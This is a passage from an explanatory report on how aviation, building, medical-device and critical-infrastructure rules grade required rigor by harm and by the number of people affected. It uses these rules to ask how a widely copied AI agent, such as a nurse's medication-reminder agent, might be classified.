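| Class | Typical airplane | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁶ | C | 62 |
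| II | Several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁷ | C | 62 |
| III | Over 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁸ | B | 69 |
| IV | Commuter | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |

The allowed failure rate falls by a factor of 1,000 from top to bottom, but the list of objectives grows by only nine. The biggest increase in objectives comes lower down, between Levels D and C, where a failure becomes more than a minor nuisance. However, the count understates the difference between Levels C and A. Some objectives require independent verification, as Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains, and Level A has more of these.

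Level A is also the top of the scale, so software that could bring down a 400-seat airliner has the same level as software that could bring down a 19-seat commuter airplane.

### Building categories

Most American building codes are based on the International Building Code (IBC), a model code that states and cities adopt and amend. The IBC uses ASCE 7, a standard from the American Society of Civil Engineers, to set the loads that a building must withstand. Designers put each building in one of four risk categories. The table below gives the main criteria for each category in the 2024 code, as reprinted in the International Code Council's *2025 Group B Proposed Changes to the I-Codes* (2025). It also gives the earthquake factors from the current ASCE 7, as reported by Showalter and Hyde (2024) in *2024 IBC Significant Structural Changes Risk Categories (IBC Chapter 16)*.

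| Risk category | Main criteria | Earthquake factor |
|---|---|---|
| I | Farm buildings, minor storage | 1.00 |
| II | Everything not in another category | 1.00 |
| III | More than 300 people in a place of public assembly, 250 in a school or day-care center, 500 in a college building or 5,000 in most other buildings | 1.25 |
| IV | Hospitals, fire and police stations, emergency shelters, public power and water plants | 1.50 |

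Engineers multiply the design earthquake force by the factor. Snow loads used to have factors too, from 0.80 in Category I to 1.20 in Category IV, but the current standard replaces them with a separate map for each category. Wind also has a separate map for each category. The International Code Council's *Demystifying Loads for Building Officials* (2024) gives the design wind as one expected once every 700 years for Category II and once every 1,700 years for Category III. Over a 50-year life, a Category II building has about a 7% chance of being hit by a wind stronger than its design wind, and a Category III building has about a 3% chance.

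These steps are coarse. A theater with 301 seats and a stadium with 60,000 are both in Category III, with the same factor of 1.25. The cutoffs are also partly political. According to the commentary to ASCE 7, quoted by Showalter and Hyde, acceptable risk is a question of public policy as well as engineering. Chicago's code, hosted by American Legal Publishing, sets the threshold for assembly buildings at 1,000 people instead of 300.

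Designers estimate a building's occupants from its floor area instead of counting actual visitors, and the estimate can be wrong. At 200 square feet per person, a parking garage of a million square feet is assigned 5,000 occupants, so large garages at airports and shopping centers could be placed in Category III. Few of them would ever hold that many people at once, and the 2024 code moved most garages to Category II. Large hotels, by contrast, stayed in Category II because public assembly was not their main purpose, although their ballrooms could hold far more people than a small theater in Category III (STRUCTURE magazine, 2021). The code now puts a building in Category III if its large assembly rooms together hold more than 2,500 people.

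The code counts occupants for ordinary buildings, but it places buildings in Category IV mostly because of their function, which in effect protects people outside who depend on them. A fire station may have a dozen firefighters in it, but everyone in the district depends on it after an earthquake. The emergency dispatch agent with three users likewise has many more people depending on it than using it.

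Some buildings have recently been classified by function instead of headcount. A nursing home once needed at least 50 patients to reach Category III, but since 2024 nearly all nursing homes have been in Category IV. Showalter and Hyde explain that the patients can't save themselves and would be hard to move if the building were out of use for weeks. In October 2025, health-care representatives tried to return some of these buildings to Category III in the next edition of the building code, but HFM Magazine's *ICC committee advances key code changes* reports that they failed at that stage. The International Code Council finalized the new edition in 2026, according to NAHB's *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026). The new edition updates the assumed number of people for several kinds of space and ties flood requirements to the risk category, according to the summary of the International Code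 Council's *2027 International Building Code*.

A building's category can also depend on what it supports. If one part of a building supplies power, water or communications that a Category IV part needs, both parts go into Category IV. This rule would be useful for the purchasing agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, which became more important as other agents came to rely on it. Three engineers proposed in 2025 to put large battery installations in Category IV too. Their proposal, published by the International Code Council, would allow Category II if the owner had an approved plan to supply the same customers from another source within an hour.

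### Limits on accidents that kill many people

Aircraft classes and building categories grade one design at a time. Regulators of dams and industrial sites often assess the societal risk of a whole site, meaning how likely it is to kill many people at once, and plot it on a frequency-number (F-N) curve.

To draw an F-N curve, an analyst lists the possible accidents at a site, with the number of deaths and the yearly frequency of each. For every number n, the analyst adds up the frequencies of all accidents that would kill n or more people. The analyst then plots this total, F(n), against n on logarithmic axes. The curve falls in steps from left to right.

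The regulator then draws a criterion line,

C(n) = L/n^α

where L is the highest yearly frequency allowed for accidents with at least one death and α sets how steeply the limit falls. The site passes if F(n) is no higher than C(n) at every n. On the logarithmic chart, the line has a slope of −α.

With a slope of −1, accidents that kill ten times as many people may happen a tenth as often. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency times deaths is then the same all along the line. With a slope of −2, such accidents may happen only a hundredth as often. TU Delft's textbook *Safety Standards* calls the first slope risk neutral and the second risk averse.

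Suppose a chemical plant can have three kinds of accident. The first kills one person and happens once in 100 years, the second kills ten and happens once in 2,000 years, and the third kills 100 and happens once in 50,000 years. The regulator sets L at 0.02 a year.

| Deaths, at least | Yearly frequency | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01052 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.00052 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
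| 100 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |

The plant passes easily if the limit has a slope of −1. With a slope of −2, it fails at ten deaths and exceeds the limit tenfold at 100. The owner would then have to work hardest to reduce the risk of the largest accident, which accounts for only 12% of the plant's expected deaths, and could do nothing about the smallest, which accounts for 59%.

### The dispute over F-N lines

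Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk*, objected that such lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. The decisions are unreasonable because they depend only on the point where a site's curve comes closest to the line or exceeds it most. Under the line C(n) = 1/n, accidents that kill n or more people may happen at most 1/n times a year. A site whose only possible accident kills ten people and happens once in ten years just meets this limit, with one expected death a year. A site whose curve follows the line from one death to 100 also just passes, but it has more than five expected deaths a year.

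Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, show the inconsistency with two systems. The first has 0.1 accidents a year, each with ten deaths, and the second has 0.01 accidents a year, each with 100. With a limit of 1/n, both are just tolerable. If one company runs both and the regulator adds their limits together, the combined limit is 2/n. The combined system should again be just tolerable, since nothing about the accidents has changed, but at its worst point it reaches only 55% of the limit:

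(0.1 + 0.01) × 10/2 = 0.55

The company could let both kinds of accident become 80% more frequent and still pass. If the regulator instead kept the limit at 1/n for the combined system, the system would fail by 10%, and the company could pass by splitting it in two again. Whether a system passes therefore depends on what counts as one system. That would be hard to settle for AI agents, since 6,000 copies of the nurse's agent could count as one system or as 6,000.

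Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a limit on average harm. An analyst would give each accident a harm score, multiply it by the accident's frequency and add up the results. If two systems each stayed within their own limits, together they would always stay within the combined limit.

The usual argument for a steep line is that the public is averse to large accidents. For example, TU Delft says people may value the loss of 1,000 lives in one explosion differently from 1,000 deaths in separate traffic accidents. Large accidents can also overwhelm the people who respond to them, as with the hospital group's faulty update. Both are good reasons to give large accidents extra weight, but neither is an answer to the charge of inconsistency, because a harm score can include the same weight. It could, for instance, count an accident with 100 deaths as 20 times as bad as one with ten.

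A better defense is that regulators need not decide on the line alone. The consultancy Risktec describes a common framework with two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, and a risk below the lower limit requires no further action from the operator. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures are impracticable or cost grossly more than they are worth. Decisions in this middle band depend on the costs and benefits of particular measures, so a flaw in the limits matters less, although it can still put a site in the wrong band.

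The objection also applies only to the line. The curve itself shows how often small and large accidents happen, which an average does not show. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, F-N charts remain the most widely used criteria among jurisdictions that explicitly consider risk in dam safety.

### A maximum number of people

Aircraft and building designers know roughly how many people to plan for before construction begins. An airplane has a fixed number of seats, and a 20th passenger seat would take it out of Part 23. A building's floor area limits how many people it can hold, and a major change of use can trigger a new assessment. Under Utah's building code amendments, published by Counsel Stack, a building must meet the full earthquake requirements if a change of use moves it to a higher risk category or at least doubles the number of people it is designed to hold.

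The nurse's agent has no seats or floor area, so when she wrote its instructions she could not have worked out how many patients would one day depend on it. It spread from one nurse to 6,000 without anyone having to rebuild anything or apply for a permit. Her supplier could limit the number of accounts, but that would cap the number of users, not the number of people who depend on the agent.

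## Medical devices: rules based on harm to one patient

Medical device law classifies devices by their purpose and the harm they could do to a patient, with no equivalent of a seat limit. Two glucose meters with the same purpose and potential harm are in the same class even if one sells 500 units and the other sells five million. In other parts of the rules, regulators do consider the number of people, mostly to ease requirements for rare conditions and to judge how serious a problem is once a device is in use.

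### How a device gets its class

The manufacturer first writes down the device's intended purpose, including what it does, which patients it is for, and who will use it. The manufacturer then works out how badly the device could harm a patient and, for software, how much a clinical decision depends on the output. The answers determine the device's class, which determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs and who checks it.

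The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Risk to the patient or user is a major factor in a device's class, according to FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*. FDA's *Regulatory Controls* explains that the class reflects how much control is needed for reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

| Class | Example | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
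| I | Dental floss | Register with FDA, label the product accurately, report serious injuries. Most devices need no FDA review before sale |
| II | Condoms | The same, plus special controls for that type of device, such as performance standards. The manufacturer usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale |
| III | Implanted pacemakers | The general requirements, plus FDA approval before sale, usually based on clinical trials |

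A new type of device with no equivalent on the market starts in Class III, however harmless it is, until FDA agrees to put it in a lower class. The maker of a medical AI agent with no close predecessor would first have to persuade FDA to lower the agent's class.

### How far a decision depends on the software

Medical software rarely injures patients directly. It usually harms them by giving a doctor or nurse wrong information, or none, which leads to the wrong treatment. *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, therefore categorizes software by risk based on both the patient's situation and how the software's output is used.

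A situation is critical if accurate or timely treatment is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. It is serious if treatment is important but not normally so urgent, so users have a chance to notice errors. Software counts as treating or diagnosing if its output leads to immediate or near-term action. It drives clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment, or supports the safe use of medicines. It informs clinical management if its output does not lead to immediate or near-term action.

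The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, divides medical devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 in its Annex VIII covers software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is in Class I.

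The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the EU's member states, links Rule 11 to the IMDRF matrix in *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). Each cell below gives the IMDRF category (I to IV), then the EU class.

| Patient's situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
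| Critical | IV / Class III | III / Class IIb | II / Class IIa |
| Serious | III / Class IIb | II / Class IIa | I / Class IIa |
| Non-serious | II / Class IIa | I / Class IIa | I / Class IIa |

IMDRF puts software that analyzes brain scans of acute stroke patients in Category IV. A program that calculates mealtime insulin doses is in Category II, and one that stores old blood pressure readings is in Category I.

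An independent organization called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's work for devices in Class IIa and above. AI devices that need this assessment are also high-risk under the EU AI Act. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Rule 11 to put some software in lower classes, which would exempt its makers from this assessment, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic Devices Regulations* (2025). The Commission's reasons included unnecessary costs and delays in patients' access to devices, according to Amand-Eeckhout's (2026) briefing for the European Parliament. Legislators were still considering the proposal in March 2026.

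In its 2014 framework, IMDRF noted that people can copy medical software many times, often outside the manufacturer's control, and listed the method of distribution among the factors that affect patient safety. But neither copying nor the method of distribution changes the software's category. The framework also refers to public health, but in its examples this means the spread of disease. Software that screens for a pandemic pathogen is in Category IV because the infection could spread, regardless of how many laboratories run the software.

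A supplement, IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), comes closer to taking the number of patients into account. It suggests that manufacturers describe whether an update will apply to one patient, a clinic, a region, a country or the world, and consider whether the software is a single point of failure. Its questions about patients cover who they are and how vulnerable they are, but not how many there will be.

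### What each software class adds

A separate international standard, IEC 62304, sets out the work required to develop and maintain medical software. It sorts software into three safety classes, again based on the worst harm a failure could do.

| Class | Possible harm | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury, or no unacceptable risk | Plan the work, write down the requirements, test the finished system, control changes, investigate problems |
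| B | Non-serious injury | Also design the architecture, verify each unit of code, test the units together, trace hazards to possible software causes |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also write and verify a detailed design for every unit, apply stricter acceptance criteria to the code, separate critical parts from the rest where safety requires it |

Manufacturers assume the software will fail when they assign the class. IMDRF likewise suggests setting the probability of software failure to 1, because experts do not agree on how to estimate it. Butler and Finelli's calculations support that caution. However, manufacturers then rate an agent that misses one reminder in 100 the same as one that misses one in 30,000.

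Since its 2015 amendment, the standard has let manufacturers consider safeguards outside the software, including hospital procedures. If staff reliably check a program's output against another record, the manufacturer may be able to justify a lower safety class.

### Why the number of patients is left out

The ethical reason is that each patient is owed the same protection. Someone connected to an infusion pump has the same claim to a safe device whether the manufacturer has sold ten or ten thousand.

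A simple calculation supports leaving the number out when regulators decide whether to allow a device. US law tells FDA to weigh the probable benefit of using a device against the probable risk of injury. If each use brings a benefit b and has a probability p of doing harm s, the net benefit of N uses is

N × (b − p·s)

The number of patients, N, affects the size of a device's total net benefit but not whether it is positive. A device worth using on one patient is worth using on a million similar patients, and a dangerous device does not become acceptable because few people have it. Basing the class on N would also be impractical, because the manufacturer needs to know the class before selling anything, when N is still a guess.

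The calculation does not determine how much rigor is worth paying for, which still rises with N under the 1/N rule. It also leaves out common-cause failures.

### Exemptions for rare conditions

American law relaxes some requirements for devices that few people need. The humanitarian device exemption covers devices for a disease or condition that affects no more than 8,000 people in the United States a year, a limit Congress raised in 2016 from just under 4,000. The manufacturer doesn't have to meet the usual standard for showing that the device is effective, but must show that it poses no unreasonable or significant risk and that its probable benefit outweighs the risk. The exemption is normally available only if no comparable device is on the market, and a local review committee must approve the device's use at each hospital.

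The exemption exists because producing evidence has a large fixed cost. If a clinical trial costs $20 million, that comes to $25 per patient for a device used by 800,000 people, but $2,500 per patient for one used by 8,000. There may also be too few patients to study. By the rule of three, showing that a complication occurs in fewer than one patient in 100 requires observing about 300 patients who don't have it. For a condition with 50 new patients a year, finding that many would take six years even if every patient enrolled.

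For a treatment, the limit of 8,000 applies to people with the condition, but for a diagnostic device, FDA's regulations apply it to everyone who would undergo the test. A test for a disease that affects 500 babies a year would not qualify if hospitals used it to screen every newborn. Because the limit is on people rather than devices, manufacturers that have shipped more than 8,000 devices must explain how many each patient uses. If several patients share a device, manufacturers must estimate how many people it has treated or diagnosed.

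The custom-device exemption is much narrower. It lets a manufacturer make up to five units a year of a particular type of device without premarket approval, each made to order for an individual doctor or dentist. The device must meet a need that no other device available in the country can meet, and the condition must be so rare that clinical studies would be impractical. The exemption would not cover the nurse's agent, because missed medication is a common problem. Even if it did, the sixth copy in a year would exceed the limit.

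Both exemptions make the requirements lighter when numbers are small. Neither makes them heavier than the normal class when numbers are large.

### Devices that a hospital makes for itself

When a health institution makes and uses its own device, the EU exempts the device from most of the Medical Device Regulation, but not from the relevant safety and performance requirements. MDCG's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) gives the example of software that staff use on site. The institution needs a quality management system, a public declaration, and documents that show how it made the device and how well the device works. It must also show why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs.

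Two limits prevent an institution from supplying the whole country this way. It may not transfer the device to another legal entity, and the exemption does not apply to manufacture on an "industrial scale". The regulation does not define that phrase, but MDCG recommends judging each case on factors such as production volume, commercial aspects and the manufacturing process. Production volume is a poor guide for software, since a hospital can write one program and let thousands of people use it without producing anything more.

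The limit on transfers has little to do with the number of patients, because several hospitals can belong to one legal entity and a single hospital building can house several legal entities. A chain with 4,500 beds might therefore share a device among its hospitals, while two independent clinics with ten beds each could not share one.

The Commission's proposal would loosen this limit too. Institutions could pass devices to one another if that served public health, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Wording quoted by the Association for Laboratory Medicine would require both institutions to track the device and the recipient to report incidents back. Accounts differ on whether institutions would still have to show that no equivalent is on the market. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports that this condition would be removed, while Simmons & Simmons'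 *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* mentions its removal only for diagnostic tests on samples from the body.

### Counting people after a device goes on sale

Manufacturers in the EU must monitor their devices after they go on sale. For Classes IIa, IIb and III, they write regular safety reports that include sales volume and an estimate of how many people use the device. They update these reports at least once a year for Classes IIb and III, and at least every two years for Class IIa. For Class I, they write a simpler report that the regulation does not require to include these figures, so the maker of a Class I app with ten million users may never have to estimate that number for a regulator.

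Reporting deadlines also depend partly on how far the harm could spread. A manufacturer has up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 if someone has died or unexpectedly suffered a serious decline in health, and 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. The European Union's regulation lists how often the device is used and the population affected among the factors for authorities to consider when they assess an incident.

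The FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device already on sale if, for example, a failure would probably have serious health consequences, the device stays in the body for more than a year, or it has significant use in children. A large number of adult patients is not a ground for such an order.

In both systems, a device's class does not change as its sales grow. A problem with a popular device may get a faster or stronger response, but the manufacturer does not have to do more testing beforehand to prevent it.

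### Tests that outgrew their laboratories

The history of laboratory-developed tests shows what can happen when a small local service grows under an exemption with no numerical limit. A laboratory-developed test is a diagnostic test that one laboratory designs and runs itself. Congress gave FDA broad authority over medical devices in 1976. FDA considered these tests devices but generally chose not to enforce the device rules for them. At the time, most of the tests came from local laboratories that ran them in small numbers, often for rare conditions. Specialists at these laboratories worked closely with the patients' doctors.

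Over the following decades some of these tests became national services. At a central laboratory, companies tested samples from across the country for common conditions, including cancer, often with automated equipment and complex software. Each test still took place in the laboratory that had designed it, so the same leniency applied.

FDA proposed closer oversight in 2014 but shelved the plan, and a bill in Congress stalled in 2022. In May 2024 the agency issued a rule that would have ended its general leniency in stages over four years. FDA estimated that nearly 80,000 tests from about 1,200 laboratories were already in use. It planned to leave most existing tests without premarket review, and to make allowances for hospital laboratories that served an unmet need among their own health system's patients.

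The agency argued that the original reasons for leniency no longer applied. A false result could lead a patient to miss a treatment or receive a harmful one, and a company selling the same test as a kit would need FDA review. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 already required inspections of laboratories and their staff, but those inspections did not establish that a test's results were clinically meaningful before it launched.

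Laboratories answered that their tests were professional services already subject to that law. They warned that the cost, which FDA estimated at more than $1 billion a year, would lead hospitals to drop tests for rare diseases and make it harder to improve existing tests. They also noted that FDA's requirements had delayed laboratories' own COVID-19 tests in early 2020.

On 31 March 2025, a federal court in Texas vacated the rule in a case brought by the American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology. The judge concluded that Congress had given FDA power over physical products and had dealt with laboratory services separately. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 FDA restored the earlier text of its regulations.

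The court ruled on who had the authority and left open whether a national test needs more scrutiny than a local one. FDA made a good point about growth, but its rule set no threshold for the number of patients tested. A threshold could have addressed some complaints about cost to small laboratories, though the court would still have struck down the rule. By 2024, so many patients and doctors depended on the existing tests that even FDA proposed to leave most of them in place.

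### AI devices and updates

FDA classifies AI devices by their purpose and risk and has no special class for them. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices kept that approach and recommended what manufacturers should submit and monitor over a product's life. Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is harder to fit into this approach because its range of outputs is so wide. In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had yet authorized.

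The bigger change is that FDA can now approve updates in advance. A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission, but a 2022 law lets the agency approve a predetermined change control plan instead. According to FDA guidance reissued in August 2025, the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and their benefits and risks. It should also specify whether a change will reach every device or only some. Solicitors Journal reports that the European proposal would allow similar plans.

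Such a plan would suit an agent whose maker controls when the model changes. It would not cover a model that the supplier replaced without notice, because the maker would have had no chance to run the promised tests.

### Classifying the nurse's agent

In the United States, the nurse's agent may not be a medical device. A 2016 law excludes software for health professionals if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals, and it must work with ordinary medical information, support decisions about care, and let the professional review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on them. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, which could help an agent that reports a dose is due qualify for the exclusion.

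The agent meets the first three conditions. It probably meets the fourth if each reminder shows the chart entry behind it and leaves the nurse time to check. But the agent's most dangerous failure is failing to send a reminder, and the nurse cannot review the basis for a reminder she never received.

Even if the agent were a device, the first nurse might not count as its manufacturer. Under FDA's policy on medical apps, a doctor who makes an app for their own practice and lets colleagues there use it is not a manufacturer, but a doctor who promotes the app to doctors generally is. By analogy, the nurse could share her agent with the ward without becoming a manufacturer. Whether she could share it with the hospital group is less certain, because the policy sets no maximum size for a practice.

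In the EU, general-purpose software is not a medical device even when a hospital uses it, so the rules don't cover the commercial model on its own. They also wouldn't cover a program that only stored or displayed the chart. The nurse's agent is probably a device because it works out which treatment each patient needs next, although a national authority could disagree.

| | First nurse | Ward of 40 nurses | Group of 6,000 nurses |
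|---|---|---|---|
| Device under US law | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| IMDRF category | II | II | III if it covers critical patients |
| EU class | IIa | IIa | IIb if it covers critical patients |
| EU in-house exemption | Possible | Possible | Possible within one legal entity |
| IEC 62304 class | C, or lower with a reliable check | C, or lower with a reliable check | C, or lower with a reliable check |

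The agent supports the safe use of medicines, so IMDRF's matrix counts it as driving clinical management. That puts it in Category II on an ordinary ward. If the hospital group's 150 wards include intensive care, the agent rises to Category III, even if only one nurse uses it there, because IMDRF assigns software to the highest category among its intended uses. Growth can therefore raise the category indirectly by bringing in sicker patients, but the agent would stay in Category II if all 6,000 nurses using it worked on ordinary wards.

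A missed dose of insulin could seriously injure a patient, which points to Class C under IEC 62304. The hospital could argue for a lower class because nurses also check the chart. That argument weakens if the nurses get out of practice at checking it, so a lower class that was justified when the agent was new might not be a few years later.

Under the EU's in-house exemption, the hospital would have to prepare paperwork even for the first nurse, though it may not know about the agent. If the whole group is one legal entity, the same exemption might cover all 6,000 nurses. Under the current rules, the group would lose the exemption if it gave a copy of the agent to an independent ten-bed clinic.

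## Critical-infrastructure software: rules based on function and service size

A faulty medical device usually harms the patient using it, but when software at a power plant or a payment company fails, people far away can lose electricity or access to their money. The rules for such software measure its importance in several ways. Safety engineers grade each protective function by the accident it prevents. Grid and cybersecurity rules use the size of the service, and financial regulators look at how many important companies rely on a supplier and how easily they could replace it.

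### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, such as a system that closes a valve when the pressure in a chemical reactor gets too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it as a general standard that individual industries can adapt. Engineers use it to assign a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 to each safety function rather than to a whole product.

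Each level has a band of permitted failure rates that depends on how often the function has to act. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains that a low-demand system acts no more than once a year, so engineers measure its probability of failing when needed. For systems that act more often or continuously, they measure failures per hour.

| Level | Low demand: chance of failure when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
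|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

To find the level for a low-demand function, an analyst estimates how often the accident would happen without the protection (F_np) and decides how often it would be tolerable (F_t). A version of the standard from IEC (1997) then gives the highest acceptable probability of failure on demand (PFD):

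PFD ≤ F_t / F_np

Suppose pressure in a reactor reaches a dangerous level once every five years, the resulting explosion would kill one worker, and the company tolerates such an accident once every 10,000 years. The valve system may fail on at most 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of demands, or one in 2,000, which corresponds to SIL 3.

The number of people at risk can change how reliable the system must be. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) includes it among the factors that determine tolerable risk, and suggests F-N lines for accidents that could kill several people. If the explosion would kill ten workers and the line has a slope of −1, the tolerable frequency falls to once in 100,000 years and the valve system needs SIL 4. With a slope of −2, the valve system could fail only once in 200,000 demands. The standard does not accept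 claims of a failure rate lower than one in 100,000 demands for a single system of this kind, so the company would have to add separate protection or keep people away from the reactor.

Analysts who lack reliable numbers can use a risk graph instead. They choose a category for each of four factors: how severe the consequences are, how often people are in the danger zone, whether they could escape, and how likely the event is. In the 1997 example, the consequence categories range from a minor injury through one death and several deaths to "very many people killed".

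Under IEC 61508, the company decides each function's safety integrity level (SIL) and how to determine it, within the law and its regulator's guidance, so two companies with the same equipment can arrive at different levels. A higher level requires stricter design and testing methods and a more independent assessor, who can be another person in the same company at SIL 1 but must come from a separate organization at SIL 4. A company can't avoid this work by claiming that its ordinary control software almost never fails, because software with a claimed reliability above a certain limit must meet the standard too.

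IEC points out that duplicate hardware does little to prevent software errors, and that the resulting failure rates are hard to verify. The standard therefore lets engineers treat the target as met once they have satisfied all the standard's requirements, much as DO-178C does for aircraft. Those requirements are based on experience and judgment, and nobody has measured whether meeting them keeps failures to one in 10,000.

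A large language model would be especially hard to build to them, because its developers cannot fully specify what it should do with every input. The 2010 edition also recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A developer could keep the model out of the safety function and assign the SIL to a simpler component. For the nurse's agent, that could be the monitor that catches missed reminders.

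### Megawatts on the grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards deal with cybersecurity. Under one of them, CIP-002, owners identify the computer systems that could disrupt the grid within 15 minutes and rate each one's impact as high, medium or low. The main criteria in version 5.1a are:

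| Impact | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| High | Control centers that oversee reliability across a region, or that balance supply and demand for at least 3,000 megawatts (MW) of generation |
| Medium | Systems that could disrupt at least 1,500 MW at one power plant, systems that can automatically cut off at least 300 MW of demand, equipment at 500 kilovolts or more |
| Low | All other such systems on the high-voltage grid |

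An average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so 1,500 MW would supply more than a million homes. Megawatts are therefore a rough measure of how many people depend on a plant, and engineers can read them from its specifications without having to identify those people. But they are a poor measure of how much each person depends on it. A 300 MW load could be one aluminum smelter or 250,000 homes, some with people who depend on ventilators.

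For power plants, the threshold applies to what a single computer system could disrupt. Suppose a plant has four 500 MW generating units. If one system controls all four, it can disrupt 2,000 MW and is rated medium. If each unit has separate controls, each system can disrupt only 500 MW and is rated low. Owners can reduce their obligations by separating the controls, which also reduces the risk of a common-cause failure.

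Owners rate their own systems and review the ratings at least every 15 months, and auditors check the results. For low-impact systems, owners need basic plans for areas such as access control and incident response. Medium- and high-impact systems also require background checks, monitoring, change control and recovery plans. Before changing a high-impact system, the owner normally has to test the change in an environment that resembles the live one.

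This arrangement works less well when many small sites share a supplier. Imagine 30 wind farms of 100 MW, each with a different owner, that all use the same company's software for remote maintenance. One flaw could disrupt 3,000 MW, but each owner considers only its own 100 MW and rates its system low-impact. NERC's standards bind the owners and operators of the grid but not their software suppliers, and the standard on supply-chain risk covers only medium- and high-impact systems. NERC has drafted a revision, CIP-003-11, to deal with coordinated attacks on many low-impact systems.

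### Outages that affect 5% of users

The EU's NIS2 Directive sets cybersecurity rules for 18 sectors, including energy, water, health care and digital services. It generally leaves out organizations with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover. Covered organizations must take security measures in proportion to their size, their exposure to risk and the likely severity of an incident, including its effects on society.

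The directive leaves that judgment to organizations and their national regulators, but the EU sets exact thresholds for reporting incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines a "significant" incident for several kinds of digital provider, such as cloud services, data centers, search engines, social networks and managed services, which manage other organizations' computers. According to A&O Shearman's *EU digital providers under NIS2 get final implementing regulation on cybersecurity*, an incident at a cloud service is significant if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if its availability is limited for an hour for more than 5% or more than one million of its EU users. The same thresholds apply to managed services.

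The provider must use the smaller of the two user numbers. A service with 40 EU users therefore reaches the threshold when three have trouble, and one with 6,000 users when 301 do. The threshold rises in proportion to the size of the service up to 20 million users. Above that it stays at one million, so the rule becomes stricter with size only for the largest services. A service with 200 million users has to report a problem that affects just over 0.5% of them.

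Some incidents count as significant regardless of how many users they affect. *Implementing Regulation*, a summary by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists a death, considerable damage to someone's health, and a financial loss to the provider of more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. Two smaller incidents within six months can count as one significant incident if they have the same apparent cause and their combined losses exceed the financial limit.

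The provider decides whether an incident meets the criteria. If it does, the provider must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. These criteria do not determine how much testing the provider must do beforehand. In the Microsoft outage of November 2026, for instance, they could have triggered a report on the day, but they would not have required Microsoft to test the July update on machines with more processor cores.

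They would also miss the most common failure of the nurse's agent. When the agent skips one reminder in 10,000, the service remains available to all its users. The provider would have to report the failure only if it seriously harmed a patient or met another general criterion, and only if someone traced the harm to the missing reminder.

### Suppliers that banks can't easily replace

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. They must manage their own technology risks and keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. From these registers, three EU authorities (for banking, insurance and securities markets) identify suppliers that are critical to the whole financial sector. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they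 first collected the registers and then assessed how critical each supplier was. (ICT stands for information and communications technology.)

The law has four criteria, as Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes. The authorities consider:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number and total assets of the companies that use it
- how important those companies are to the financial system
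- how much they rely on the supplier for critical or important functions
- how hard it would be to replace, either because there are few alternatives or because moving the data and work would be costly

These criteria cover how heavily customers rely on a service as well as how many customers it has. A company that sells video-call software to 1,000 banks could therefore rank below one that processes payments for 30 large banks.

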